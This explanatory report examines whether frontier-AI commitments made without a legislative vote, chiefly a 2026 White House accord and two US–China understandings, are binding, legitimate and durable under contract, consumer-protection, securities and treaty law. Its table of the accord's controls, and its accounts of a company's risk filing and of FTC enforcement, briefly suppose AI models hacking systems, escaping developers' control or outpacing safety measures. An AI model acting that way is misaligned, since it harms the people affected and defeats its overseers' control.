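# Commitments on frontier AI made by executives without legislative ratification: their legitimacy and durability

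## What counts as a commitment without ratification

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, have the money and computing power to train them. Since 2023 these companies have promised to test their models before release, guard them against theft and hold back any that prove too dangerous. Governments have also made promises, to the companies about how freely they may build and to one another about dangers that cross borders. Chief executives, presidents and ministers made most of these promises without a vote by any legislature.

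A commitment is a stated promise about future conduct that its maker intends others to rely on, whether or not a court would enforce it. It is unratified if no legislature has approved it. Such commitments exist alongside a growing number of statutes. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's note on recent federal policy, describes a wave of US state laws on transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. At the federal level, though, the Biden and Trump administrations have both often made AI policy through voluntary arrangements with companies.

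News reports use the word "executive" in two senses. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes "AI executives" meeting Donald Trump, who is head of the executive branch. In this report, "the executive" means the branch of government led by a president or cabinet, and "company chiefs" means the people who run AI companies and make promises on their behalf. Job titles are a poor guide to the difference, since both US President Trump and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 (the Accord). The distinction matters because a president or minister acts under a constitution and owes the office, directly or indirectly, to an election, while a company chief acts under powers granted by a board of directors, and the public has no vote on the appointment.

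### What a legislature adds

Ratification here means a legislature's approval of a commitment. International lawyers use the word more narrowly, for the act by which a state gives its final consent to a treaty, which the executive usually performs. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty before the president can ratify it. Presidents can also make congressional-executive agreements, which rest on an ordinary statute that Congress may pass before or after the deal. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional authority, so it is unratified as the word is used here.

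The most obvious thing a legislature adds is consent. Its members include opponents of the current government, and they can refuse or demand changes. The attendance of a friendly legislator does not amount to the legislature's consent. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, attended the White House lunch on the day of the Accord, as Associated Press reported, but the House made no decision.

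Legislatures also work largely in public, with printed texts, hearings and recorded votes. An executive can act without any of these. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the administration met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about how it would handle frontier models, but kept its rules private. The next month a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing the models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) says that members of Congress were trying to write guardrails into law and needed full access to the framework to do so.

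Commitments also differ in domestic legal force. A promise binds at most the party that made it, whereas a statute binds courts, agencies and people who never agreed to it. Treaties fall in between. In Britain a treaty changes nobody's rights at home until Parliament legislates, and in the United States some treaties operate as law once ratified while others need a further statute. The Accord lacks a statute's reach even within the industry. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD came to the White House meeting but did not sign. The Accord therefore puts no duty on those three companies.

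Finally, ratification makes a commitment harder to reverse. A government that wants to repeal a statute needs another legislative vote, whereas a US president can revoke an executive order alone. Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Ratification protects treaties less than statutes, because US presidents have claimed the power to leave treaties without the Senate's consent. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way in 2002.

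A commitment can have some of these properties without a vote. Trump posted the text of the Accord on his social network the day he signed it, so it was public, though it had neither legislative consent nor legal force. The framework for reviewing frontier models lacked even publicity. Unratified commitments are therefore not all equally deficient, and much of the argument over their legitimacy depends on which of the four properties a critic considers essential.

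### Three directions of promise

Companies make promises to governments and to the public. In July 2023 seven AI companies made commitments to the Biden White House on safety testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. It is often unclear who is entitled to complain if a company breaks such a promise. The 2026 Accord, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, includes the phrase giving "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology. On that wording, the public is an intended beneficiary, although only Trump and the company chiefs signed.

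Governments also make promises to companies, usually about what they will refrain from doing. On the morning of the Accord, at the launch of a government chatbot, Trump promised that the US government would not limit the development of AI. According to the Associated Press, he said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" of such importance. Some of the industry leaders who stood to benefit had not asked for this promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called earlier that month for leading firms to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for time to let safety measures catch up. The promise also exceeded Trump's powers, because a president can veto a bill that restricts AI and tell agencies to leave the industry alone, but cannot promise how Congress or a state legislature will vote.

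Governments usually make such commitments to each other through a non-binding instrument, which is a joint statement, memorandum or accord that the parties do not intend to create legal obligations. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden submitted no treaty to the Senate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

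### Commitments from July 2023 to November 2026

Four of the six commitments in the table date from 2026. The first is a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The details of the September US–China understanding come from a White House fact sheet summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026); "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The main source for the November understanding is an interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which AsiaOne carried from Reuters in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

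| Date | Commitment | Who made it | To whom, and what | Legislature that voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; eight more companies in September 2023 | To the Biden administration and the public: testing before release, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), sharing of information on risks | None |
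| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit | Sixteen companies | To the British and South Korean governments and the public: published safety frameworks, and no development or deployment of a model whose severe risks the company cannot keep within set limits | None |
| June 2026 | Executive order on advanced AI | President Trump | To frontier developers: a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of models before public release | None |
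| 25 September 2026 | US–China understanding, Washington | Presidents Trump and Xi | To each other: a dialogue on AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for serious incidents | None |
| 29 September 2026 | The Accord | Trump and the chiefs of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | To customers and the public: internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |
| 19 November 2026 | US–China understanding, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi, on Bessent's account | To each other: no major military operation launched by AI without a human involved | None |

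Amazon and Microsoft took part in 2023 but did not sign the Accord, while Nvidia, a chipmaker that joined only in the second group of 2023, did. The companies making commitments have changed with each administration and each meeting, so readers have to consult several documents to find out what a given company has promised.

The rows also differ in how easily outsiders can establish what the parties promised. The Accord has a published text with signatures. The November understanding is known in detail only from one side. Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it always remains under human control. These statements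 are compatible, but a promise about military operations is much easier to check against events than a general call for human control. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

### Forecasts, policy statements, regulations and contracts

Only some of what officials and company chiefs say about the future is a commitment. A forecast gives the speaker's view of what will happen, so a speaker whose forecast turns out wrong has made a mistake but has not broken a promise. Forecasts are harder to distinguish from commitments when people forecast their own behaviour. On 10 November 2026, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said of the coming dialogue with China, "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models".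 He was describing something his own government would do, and a Chinese official might reasonably have planned around it. But the exchange also depended on China, and "expect" allowed for the possibility that it would not happen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent added in the same speech that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. That agreement is a clearer case of a commitment, because a government that never opened the channel would have gone back on its word.

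Policy statements set out aims. For example, the White House (2026) used its proposed National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had not enacted, to tell legislators and the public what the administration favours. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is harder to classify. Its signatories affirm "a common commitment" to principles of trusted partnership, then express their "desire to pursue an approach to AI" that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. A useful test of a commitment is whether one can describe conduct that would plainly break it, which is difficult for a desire to pursue an approach. The passage is therefore better read as policy, even though it uses the word "commitment".

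A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under powers granted by statute, and it applies to people whether they agree or not. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the rules did not depend on their agreement. The June 2026 executive order is the borderline case. It set up what Crowell & Moring call "a voluntary regulatory regime". Federal agencies have to follow the order while it stands, but developers may decline to take part. The order belongs in the table because it is closer to an offer for developers, even though nobody outside government signed it.

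In a contract, the parties exchange promises or performance and intend the exchange to be legally binding. The Accord has named parties, a list of duties and signatures, as a contract might, but in the wording reproduced in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, only the companies take on duties, and Trump promises nothing in return. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes that the text sets no consequences for breaches. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The second comparison is hard to accept, because a constitution is law and the Accord, as Hindustan Times notes, is not legally enforceable. The Accord may still have some legal effects, since the law sometimes attaches consequences to public statements that are not contracts.

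There are three questions to ask about any such promise. The first is whether it is binding and, if so, whom it binds and which court or regulator can enforce it.

The second is its legitimacy, meaning whether its makers had the right to make it on others' behalf. Legitimacy includes legal authority, democratic consent and public acceptance, and a promise can have one without the others. The Accord raises this problem in a small way. Only six companies signed it, but Crowell & Moring observe that it purports to speak for everyone training and deploying frontier models, and many more companies deploy such models than train them.

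The third question is how long the commitment will stay in force and people will act on it, especially after its makers leave office or their interests change. The early record is mixed at best. A US–China dialogue on AI opened in Geneva in May 2024 but, according to Asia Society, did not survive the change of US administration. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one, but in September *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) still described the Geneva meeting as the last official dialogue. Jensen Huang, who signed the Accord for Nvidia, had resigned by the time of the Shenzhen summit, less than two months later. The Accord sets out what "each of our companies" will do, so on paper Nvidia's commitment continues after his departure. Trump described the relationship with China in more personal terms, telling Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries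 would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

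## When a company's promise is legally binding

A promise is legally binding if a court or regulator can hold its maker to it by ordering performance, awarding damages or imposing a penalty. It is politically binding if the maker would lose something else by breaking it, such as a government's goodwill or customers' trust. Diplomats use "politically binding" for documents like the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which 35 states signed on the understanding that it was not a treaty. A promise is morally binding if breaking it would be wrong, even if nobody could penalize the maker. Most commercial contracts are binding in all three senses. A company can also acquire legal duties through a statement it regarded as a gesture, because some areas of law attach consequences to what a company tells people, whatever it intended.

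Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A court deciding whether it is legally binding would start with the text, but would also treat his remark as evidence of what the signatories intended.

### The text of the Accord

The Accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long. The fullest quotations from it are in *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, a report by the news agency ANI published in The Tribune. The signatories first state their belief that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then set out four layers of control.

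| Layer | What each company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack into technical systems | How much monitoring is enough, and which findings should stop a release |
| Internal oversight team | Empower a team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | The team's powers, and its independence from the people selling the product |
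| External audit | Partner with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, how often audits take place and who sees the results |
| Board committee | Designate an independent committee of directors to receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and to see that problems get fixed | By when, and what makes a director independent |

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the text describes these layers as what companies "should" do. On its own, that word expresses a recommendation, so The Tribune goes too far in calling the layers mandatory. But in the firmer closing passage, the signatories call the controls critical whether or not the law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The Accord is most naturally read as a recommendation to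 the whole industry and a promise by six companies.

Besides lacking penalties, the promise has no deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text also does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies agree instead to meet regularly and work out standards. A signatory that had done nothing after two months could therefore still claim to be committed. Only fairly extreme conduct would obviously break the promise, such as publicly refusing to let any outsider assess the controls.

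The line on future legislation, "it may make sense to codify these steps", commits nobody to supporting a bill. It also implies that the steps are not yet law, so a signatory's lawyers would be sure to quote it against anyone trying to enforce the Accord.

The company chiefs' remarks differ in how settled they make the commitments sound. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters the Accord was "a start". Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said that developers were "moving together as one". Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more guarded, and said that the means of addressing AI's risks were "still under discussion". Zuckerberg went further in a social media post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He wrote that the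 leaders of every major American lab "have committed" to internal controls and several layers of audit, and that this should give people more confidence in the technology. He did not say merely that the labs should adopt these controls. For some of the legal routes below, a plain public statement like this matters more than the document he signed.

### Contract

In the United States, a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange for what it receives. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether a party has broken them. American courts do not require proof that the parties intended to be legally bound, but they generally refuse to enforce a deal if the parties made clear that they did not. English courts also require this intention, but presume it in business dealings.

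Consideration is a problem for the Accord because Trump promised nothing in it. His pledge that morning never to stifle the industry is a weak basis for a bargain, since the Accord does not mention it. A better argument is that the six companies made promises to one another. Mutual promises can count as consideration, so Google's promise to use an external auditor could in principle support Meta's. On this theory, the right to sue would belong to the other signatories, who have little reason to use it because suing a rival over weak safety controls would invite questions about their own.

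The closest precedent on intention is *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, an English case that reached the House of Lords in the 1920s. An American distributor and its British paper supplier had written into their agreement that it was an honourable pledge and not a legal one. The courts refused to enforce the agreement as a contract, although they did enforce individual orders the supplier had accepted under it. "Morally binding" is close in meaning to "honourable pledge", but the paper companies put their disclaimer in the document, while Trump made his remark to reporters. A claimant could argue that one signatory's description does not settle what the other six meant.

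A judge who accepted that argument would still have to decide what "robust" controls are and how soon a company had to have them. Customers and the public would face another obstacle, because American courts usually let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right. The Accord expresses a general hope that the public will benefit, which is rarely enough to show that intent.

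### Reliance on a promise

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise that lacks consideration. Whoever made the promise must have had reason to expect that somebody would rely on it, somebody must have relied on it and been harmed as a result, and enforcement must be necessary to avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy to what that person lost.

Two American cases show how much depends on a promise's wording. In 1993 a Michigan trial judge ordered General Motors to keep production at its Willow Run plant, because the company had won tax relief from Ypsilanti Township while talking about the jobs it would provide there. The state's court of appeals reversed the order within months, finding that GM had promised nothing and had only expressed the hopes any company expresses when it asks for tax relief. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), by contrast, a federal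 appeals court allowed a woman to pursue her claim that a Yahoo official had promised by telephone to get fake profiles of her taken down. The official had promised her personally that a specific task would be done.

The Accord falls between the two. "Are committed" is stronger than anything GM said, but the signatories were addressing everybody and did not say when they would act. The bigger difficulty is finding someone who relied on it. A bank might claim that it chose one company's model because of the promised audits, but it would have to prove this and show that it lost money as a result. Large commercial contracts also commonly state that the written terms are the whole agreement, which makes it hard for a buyer to rely on anything a chief executive said elsewhere.

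### Deception and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that there was a bargain, that the company intended to deceive, or that a particular customer relied on the statement, so it can act in many cases where a contract claim would fail.

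Voluntary privacy promises became partly enforceable in this way. From the late 1990s the FTC brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, although no general federal law required them to publish any. It also pursued companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. A company that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it would be in a similar legal position.

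Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called the Accord's voluntary commitments "laughably toothless" in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), but said that laws against deception, hacking and defective products already cover AI. Although the Accord creates no penalties of its own, what a company says about it is subject to the same law as any other advertising.

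A broken promise is hard to challenge as deception, since a company's later change of mind does not by itself make the promise deceptive. The FTC would have to show either that the company never meant to keep the promise or that it went on advertising a practice after abandoning it. Materiality could also be hard to prove, since few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's board committees. A company might also raise a free-speech defence, arguing that a joint statement with a president is political speech rather than advertising. In 2002 California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Nike, which had publicly defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but then dismissed it without ruling on the point.

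The FTC can avoid some of these problems by alleging unfairness, which does not depend on any promise. It must then show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, interprets the agency's current position as holding companies responsible for what their autonomous AI agents do. He recalls that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, took a narrower view two years earlier. Ferguson dissented when the agency penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, arguing that other people's possible misuse of a general tool did not meet the unfairness test.

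#### What an FTC order can and cannot do

Most FTC cases end in a consent order, which a company accepts without admitting that it broke the law. The order typically lasts 20 years. It can forbid the company to repeat a false claim and require it to run a safety or privacy programme and undergo regular outside assessments. An order could therefore turn the Accord's external audit into a legal duty for a particular company. Breaching an order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaching a 2012 privacy order.

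The FTC's powers over a first offence are much weaker. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main means of winning refunds for consumers in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. An order must also be reasonably related to the conduct that prompted it, so the FTC could not use a misleading advertisement to impose a complete system of AI regulation. The order does not bind competitors, and consumers cannot sue to enforce it.

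A later commission can also withdraw an order. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency then set aside its order against Rytr while continuing to pursue companies for false claims about their AI products. Congress can cut back the agency's powers, as it did after the FTC proposed in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary food to children (Techdirt, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026).

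#### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The investigation began earlier in the year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). It also covers METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates frontier models and is the kind of organisation a company might choose as its external evaluator under the Accord.

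On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards. Investigators would need both kinds of document to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from senior managers at Anthropic. An FTC spokesman said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). As of Infobae's report on 4 November, the agency had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony.

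The investigation began before the Accord, so it cannot have started as an attempt to enforce it. Whether the FTC would ever use Section 5 to enforce the Accord depends partly on the president who signed it. Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Ferguson co-chairs the task force that Trump set up after the signing. Khan doubted that an agency in this administration would seriously investigate company chiefs who have private lunches with the president. The demands for documents and the call for testimony are some evidence against her view, though the investigation could still end without a case.

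States can also enforce such promises, because most have their own laws against deceptive practices, and some of those laws allow penalties for a first offence. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. That case concerns claims about a product rather than the Accord, but it too relies on the idea that a public assurance about safety can be deceptive.

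### Misstatements to investors

Securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them about something important to the value of its shares. Anthropic became subject to the strictest part of this law when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, such as a remark at the White House, investors generally have to use the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and that the statement caused them to lose money.

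When investors sue a company for misleading them, courts often dismiss the claim because the company's statement was too vague for a sensible investor to rely on. The phrase "robust internal controls" is too vague in this way, whereas a statement that an independent auditor reviewed the company's controls in March is specific enough to be true or false.

Companies also protect themselves by warning investors about risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks take up nearly a third of the 335-page document. One warning, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, is that Anthropic's models might develop too quickly for the company to implement adequate safety measures. thezvi's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company will accept evaluators embedded in its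 offices but will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does. An investor who had read these passages would have little basis for claiming that Anthropic had guaranteed a safe pace.

Warning investors about a risk does not protect a company from liability if the risk has already materialised. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company. They alleged that its filings described security failures as a possibility when the company already knew about one. But securities law protects people from financial loss, and keeping a safety promise costs money, so a company's share price could rise if it quietly dropped its controls. Investors would then have no loss to sue over, however much danger the decision had created for everyone else.

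### Undertakings to state attorneys general

OpenAI's commitments to Delaware and California in October 2025 are probably the firmest promises about governance that a frontier developer has made to American officials. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charitable assets. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Either attorney general could have sued to stop it. After long negotiations, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection that listed OpenAI's commitments, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

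Under these terms the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release. On safety and security questions, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

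OpenAI's promises have much of what the Accord lacks. OpenAI made them to identifiable officials, who in return did not oppose the restructuring, and the terms are specific enough for a judge to apply. If OpenAI broke the promises, an attorney general could sue, and could rely on charity law instead if a court declined to treat the documents as a contract.

The main weakness is that the states' leverage came from OpenAI's history as a charity. Neither could have obtained the same terms from Nvidia or Meta, which never held charitable assets. Enforcement also depends on elected officials, who may agree to relax the terms or decide that a breach is not worth a lawsuit. Members of the public generally cannot sue in their place.

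### Who can bind a company

The analysis so far has assumed that the signatories had authority to commit their companies. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, places a company's business under the direction of its board, which delegates much of this power to a chief executive and other officers. An officer has actual authority to do whatever the board, the company's rules or its settled practice allow. An officer has apparent authority if the company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the officer can act for it, even if the board has privately said otherwise. American courts usually hold that a company's president can bind it in the ordinary course of business but needs the board's approval for extraordinary transactions.

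Hiring an outside evaluator or setting up an internal team is ordinary business for a frontier developer, so a company chief could probably promise either. Brockman is OpenAI's president, not its chief executive, but an outsider could reasonably assume that a company's president spoke for it at a public signing. But a company chief who promises a board committee is predicting how the other directors will vote, because only a board can create a committee of its own members. It is also not always clear which board the Accord means, because Google's parent company has its own directors and, as the Associated Press notes, xAI is now part of SpaceX.

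Some company chiefs can be confident of their boards' support. Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's filing, the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and with employees' support they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has powers over the choice of directors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* adds that Anthropic warns shareholders they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. Promises from people with this much control are more credible while they stay, but they can also easily reverse them.

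A company is a legal person that continues when its officers change, so a new chief executive inherits its contracts and must honour them, negotiate a way out or pay damages. But if a promise has no legal force, a new chief executive can withdraw from it by announcing the decision, as could the person who made it. Huang's successor at Nvidia would probably have no contractual duty to keep the Accord. A board resolution adopting the four layers would give more protection, since a chief executive could not lawfully ignore it, though a later board could repeal it by an ordinary vote.

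### If a signatory dismissed its auditor after six months

Suppose a signatory appoints an external auditor in October 2026, dismisses it the following April and does not look for another. The Accord sets no minimum period, but it would be a poor reading of the text to conclude that the company kept its word by partnering with an auditor for six months. The controls are meant to cover training and deployment, which continue after April, and the board committee cannot receive external auditors' reports if there are no external auditors. Replacing the auditor within a few weeks would probably not be a breach.

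A contract claim by the government would probably fail because the promise lacked consideration and definite terms. The auditor might have a claim under its own contract with the company, but most likely only for unpaid fees, since courts rarely force a business to keep using a service it no longer wants. A customer would be best placed if its purchase agreement had mentioned the audits, because it could then sue on that agreement without relying on the Accord. Otherwise, the customer would have to show that it bought because of the promise and lost money when the company broke it.

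The FTC's case would depend on facts that outsiders might not learn for some time. If the company's website still advertised independent audits in June, the agency would have a straightforward claim of deception. It would also have a good claim if internal emails from September 2026 showed that managers already planned to drop the auditor once public attention faded, because the statement of commitment would then have been false when the company made it. If the company sincerely meant to continue, changed its mind over the cost and said so publicly, the FTC would have a very weak case. Investors could sue if the company hid the dismissal behind reassuring statements and the share price fell when the truth came out, but prompt disclosure would remove most of their case.

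If the company were OpenAI, its commitments to Delaware and California would not directly prevent the dismissal. They cover the Foundation's control and its safety committee, and do not require an external auditor of this kind. The committee could still block a new model's release until the company hired one. A statute that required outside audits, as Illinois's does, could make the dismissal unlawful for any developer it covered, whatever the Accord said.

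On most of these routes, the company's legal risk depends less on dismissing its auditor than on whether it is honest about doing so. A signatory that announced it was dropping its auditor would annoy the White House and worry some customers, but it would probably face no penalty under the Accord or the law of deception.

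## What the US executive may promise without Congress

A president's promise to another country can bind the United States under international law and still leave an American AI developer free to ignore it. American law determines whether agencies, companies and state governments have to act on the promise.

### Four routes to an international commitment

The Constitution describes in detail only one way to make an international agreement, the Article II treaty. Three others have developed in practice, and treaties account for fewer than one in ten of the binding agreements the United States has made since the Second World War.

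| Route | Who approves it | Force inside the United States | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, after which the president ratifies | Federal law if it is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without further legislation; otherwise it needs a statute | New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress, by ordinary statute, before or after the deal | The same as the statute behind it | The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), 1993 |
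| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Can override state law in a few fields; on the prevailing view, cannot override a federal statute | The 1933 settlement with the Soviet Union |
| Non-binding instrument | Nobody outside the executive | None | The Helsinki Final Act, 1975 |

According to published accounts, the US–China understandings of September and November 2026 are non-binding. A non-binding agreement can still work well if the president already has the power to do what it describes. The president commands the armed forces, so he could carry out the American side of the November understanding by ordering the Defense Department to keep a human involved in major military operations. It would be much harder for him to keep a promise about which AI models private companies train.

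### Whether a statute can replace the two-thirds vote

A congressional-executive agreement is usually easier to approve than a treaty. With every senator present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. An ordinary bill needs a majority in each house and, in practice, 60 senators to end debate, unless Congress has set up a faster procedure. NAFTA passed the Senate by 61 votes to 38, which was enough for a statute but less than the two-thirds required for a treaty.

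Scholars have long disagreed about whether the Constitution allows this substitution. Myres McDougal and Asher Lans argued in 1945 that the two forms were interchangeable. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove made the best-known defence of this view in 1995, arguing that the elected branches and the voters had in effect settled the matter in the 1940s, when memories of the Senate's refusal to approve the Treaty of Versailles made the two-thirds rule look dangerous. Defenders also point out that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and does not describe treaties as the only way to make an international agreement.

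Laurence Tribe replied that this reading leaves the two-thirds rule with no purpose, because no president would accept the harder vote if the easier one had the same effect. He argued that a change of that size needs a constitutional amendment. John Yoo later took a middle position, in which a statute can approve agreements on matters that Congress could regulate anyway, such as trade, but other agreements need a two-thirds Senate vote. The courts have stayed out of the dispute. When opponents of NAFTA challenged it, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the case raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches.

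The dispute may matter less for AI than for other subjects. Training a commercial model is economic activity that Congress can regulate, so even on Yoo's view a statute could probably approve a limit on it. Some senators would object that a deal with China about a technology with military uses is arms control, for which presidents have usually sought treaties. But Richard Nixon sent his 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles to both houses, which approved it by joint resolution. A practical advantage of using a statute is that the same bill can approve the agreement, forbid companies to exceed the limit, and set penalties.

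### Recognition of governments and settlement of claims

Sole executive agreements are the harder problem because the Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land, does not mention them. Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements* explains that most judges and scholars at first concluded that these agreements could not override state law. The Supreme Court held otherwise in *United States v. Belmont* (1937).

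The case concerned money that a Russian company, Petrograd Metal Works, had deposited with August Belmont, a private banker in New York. The Soviet government nationalised the company in 1918 and claimed its assets abroad. When Franklin Roosevelt recognised that government in 1933, it assigned its claims against Americans to the United States under the Litvinov Assignment. The United States then sued Belmont's executors for the deposit. The lower courts dismissed the suit because confiscation was contrary to New York's public policy. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that recognition and the assignment formed a single transaction, that the president could complete it without the Senate, and that state policy could not block it. The ruling was limited because it concerned a former Russian company's property and an agreement tied to recognition.

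*United States v. Pink* (1942) applied the same assignment to the New York branch of a Russian insurance company. The state's insurance superintendent had paid the branch's domestic creditors and still held more than $1 million, which the New York courts wanted to distribute to foreign creditors and others. The Supreme Court held that the federal claim came first. It reasoned that the power to recognise a government includes the power to clear away obstacles to recognition, such as unsettled claims. Later courts have kept close to the two subjects in these cases, recognition and claims. Teaching American History's *U.S. v. Belmont* therefore now reads *Pink* too broadly when it concludes that the case gave executive agreements a status similar to treaties.

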